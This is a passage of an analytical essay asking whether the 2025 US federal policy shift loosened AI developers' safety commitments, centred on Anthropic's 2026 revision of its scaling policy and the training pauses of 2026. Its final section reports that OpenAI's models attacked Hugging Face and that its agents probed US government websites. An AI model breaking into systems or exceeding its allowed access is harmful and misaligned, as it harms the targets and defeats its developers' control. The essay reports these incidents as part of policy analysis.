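The recovery lasted only a few months, though, and not all of it depended on the government. OpenAI's board gave its committee powers on its own, and could have kept or removed them under any administration. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first safety frameworks in February 2025, after the change in policy, so the improvement did not stop everywhere at once.

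Revoking an order could weaken promises that the order did not enforce, most plausibly by changing what developers expected of future law. A safeguard that slows a company down is easier to justify if the law will soon require the same of its rivals, because the disadvantage is temporary. If no such law is coming, the company may be at a disadvantage for as long as it keeps the safeguard. Safety staff also can no longer tell their managers that a regulator will ask for the same thing next year.

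Trump's second order, of 23 January 2025, fits this account. It was meant to remove policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" but, as Fortune (2025) noted, did not name any. Developers could tell from it that the government was unlikely to add new rules, though not which existing ones it would remove.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The best evidence for a policy effect is what Anthropic wrote when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The policy had included a pledge to pause since its first version, as GovAI notes. The new version splits the old safeguard requirements into measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

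The gap between Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans is widest for the most powerful models. If a model could do the work of a large team of top researchers, or greatly speed it up, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for such a model is less definite. It includes ambitious security research, close monitoring of the company's AI development, tests of the model's behaviour, and public reports that an outside expert would review.

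Anthropic will still delay a model in two situations. If it has a significant lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If all of its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither rule applies when a close competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is when the old pledge would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

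The 2026 policy is stricter in some respects. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in certain cases give outside reviewers an almost complete version. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, although it can change these goals and will grade its own progress. But much of the policy relies on public pressure, and Anthropic had warned in its 2024 letter to Newsom that transparency alone could leave companies with weak safety plans "facing only the very soft incentive of public disapproval".

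Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post announcing the change, gives three reasons. Only one of them is directly about politics.

Anthropic found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing a test does not prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. These problems do not depend on who is president. Anthropic had a similar one under Biden, when it dropped its sixfold safety margin in October 2024 and explained that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

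The company also doubted that it could meet the requirements for its higher safety levels on its own. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This would be a problem under any government, but a government that gave AI safety a higher priority might have offered more help.

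The remaining reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had yet to gain traction at the federal level. This is direct evidence that the policy turn influenced a major decision. However, Anthropic's complaint covered three years of slow government action, and Biden was president for nearly two of them. Anthropic had also told Newsom in August 2024, five months before the turn, that it feared Congress would not act in time.

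Anthropic's account of its motives is fairly credible, because it admitted that parts of its original plan had failed and its technical complaints match the ones it made in 2024. The account still deserves some caution, since blaming politicians and rivals is more comfortable for a company than admitting that a promise has become too hard to keep. I think the policy turn made it easier for Anthropic to drop the pledge and may have brought the decision forward, but that the company would have struggled to keep the pledge under a friendlier government too.

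### Competition, money and more capable models

Anthropic's main argument for its policy is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators were involved.

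Competition and policy may not be fully separate explanations. Competition puts a developer that pauses at a disadvantage, and regulation could reduce that disadvantage by making every developer pause together. If Anthropic would have kept its pledge had it faced either weaker rivals or stronger rules, then both the competition and the lack of rules were necessary for the change, and it would be meaningless to assign half the responsibility to each.

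Competition also increased when the policy changed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. R1 performed close to the best American models at a much lower price. Comparing a company's behavior before and after that date cannot separate its reaction to DeepSeek from its reaction to Trump.

Financial pressure favored looser commitments both before and after the 2025 policy change. OpenAI's investors agreed to terms in October 2024 that reportedly let them ask for their money back if the company did not restructure. Anthropic promised in 2023 to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. It has since announced a $65 billion funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and has confidentially filed a draft registration with the SEC, an early step toward selling shares to the public. Investors who pay that much expect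 rapid growth, and a long pause would disappoint them no matter who was president.

More capable models may explain the timing best. A promise to add safeguards at a certain capability level requires little of a developer while every model is far below that level. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model in May 2025. That month, it also changed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. In March, it had dropped its promise to define each safety level before building a model at the level below. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes. For example, it argued that the people it was most worried about at ASL-3 were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it.

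These changes came two and four months after the policy turn, so their timing fits either politics or model capability as the main cause. In principle, comparing companies could distinguish the two. American developers should have loosened their policies at about the same time, whatever their models could do, if politics was the main cause, but as their own models approached a threshold if capability was. The comparison is difficult because the leading developers' models improved at similar speeds and only a few companies had detailed thresholds.

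The law also became stricter in some places. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice call for frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. According to GovAI, the companies' own frameworks helped lay the foundation for these rules. By early 2026, a large developer in California had firmer legal duties on safety than in 2024, even though federal policy was more permissive. However, a company can satisfy such a law with a weak framework, because it has to publish a plan but does not have to pause.

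### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training. No federal rule required them to, and the testing scheme Trump had set up in June was voluntary.

OpenAI's first pause came after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

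In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). The company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

If developers did only what federal policy required, none of these pauses would have happened. The companies had other reasons to be careful. Breaking into another organisation's computers can be a crime whatever the government thinks of AI safety, and a developer whose models do this risks lawsuits and lost customers. Many of the people who run these companies are probably also worried about what their models might do next.

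The pauses also show how far a company's conduct can differ from its written policy. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI left its promise of computing power in place but, according to people who knew the team, failed to deliver it. In 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, then paused some training six months later. The documents alone would show no change at OpenAI and only a loss of caution at Anthropic.

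But a pause after an accident offers weaker protection than a promise to stop before one. OpenAI acted only after its models had attacked another company, whereas the 2023 frameworks were supposed to identify dangerous abilities in advance. Most of the pauses were also short or partial, and both companies could decide for themselves when to end them.

The pauses also do not prove that federal policy made no difference. A government that required independent checks might have caught the problems earlier or kept training on hold for longer. Both companies worked under the same permissive government in 2026, so comparing them cannot show what a stricter government would have achieved.
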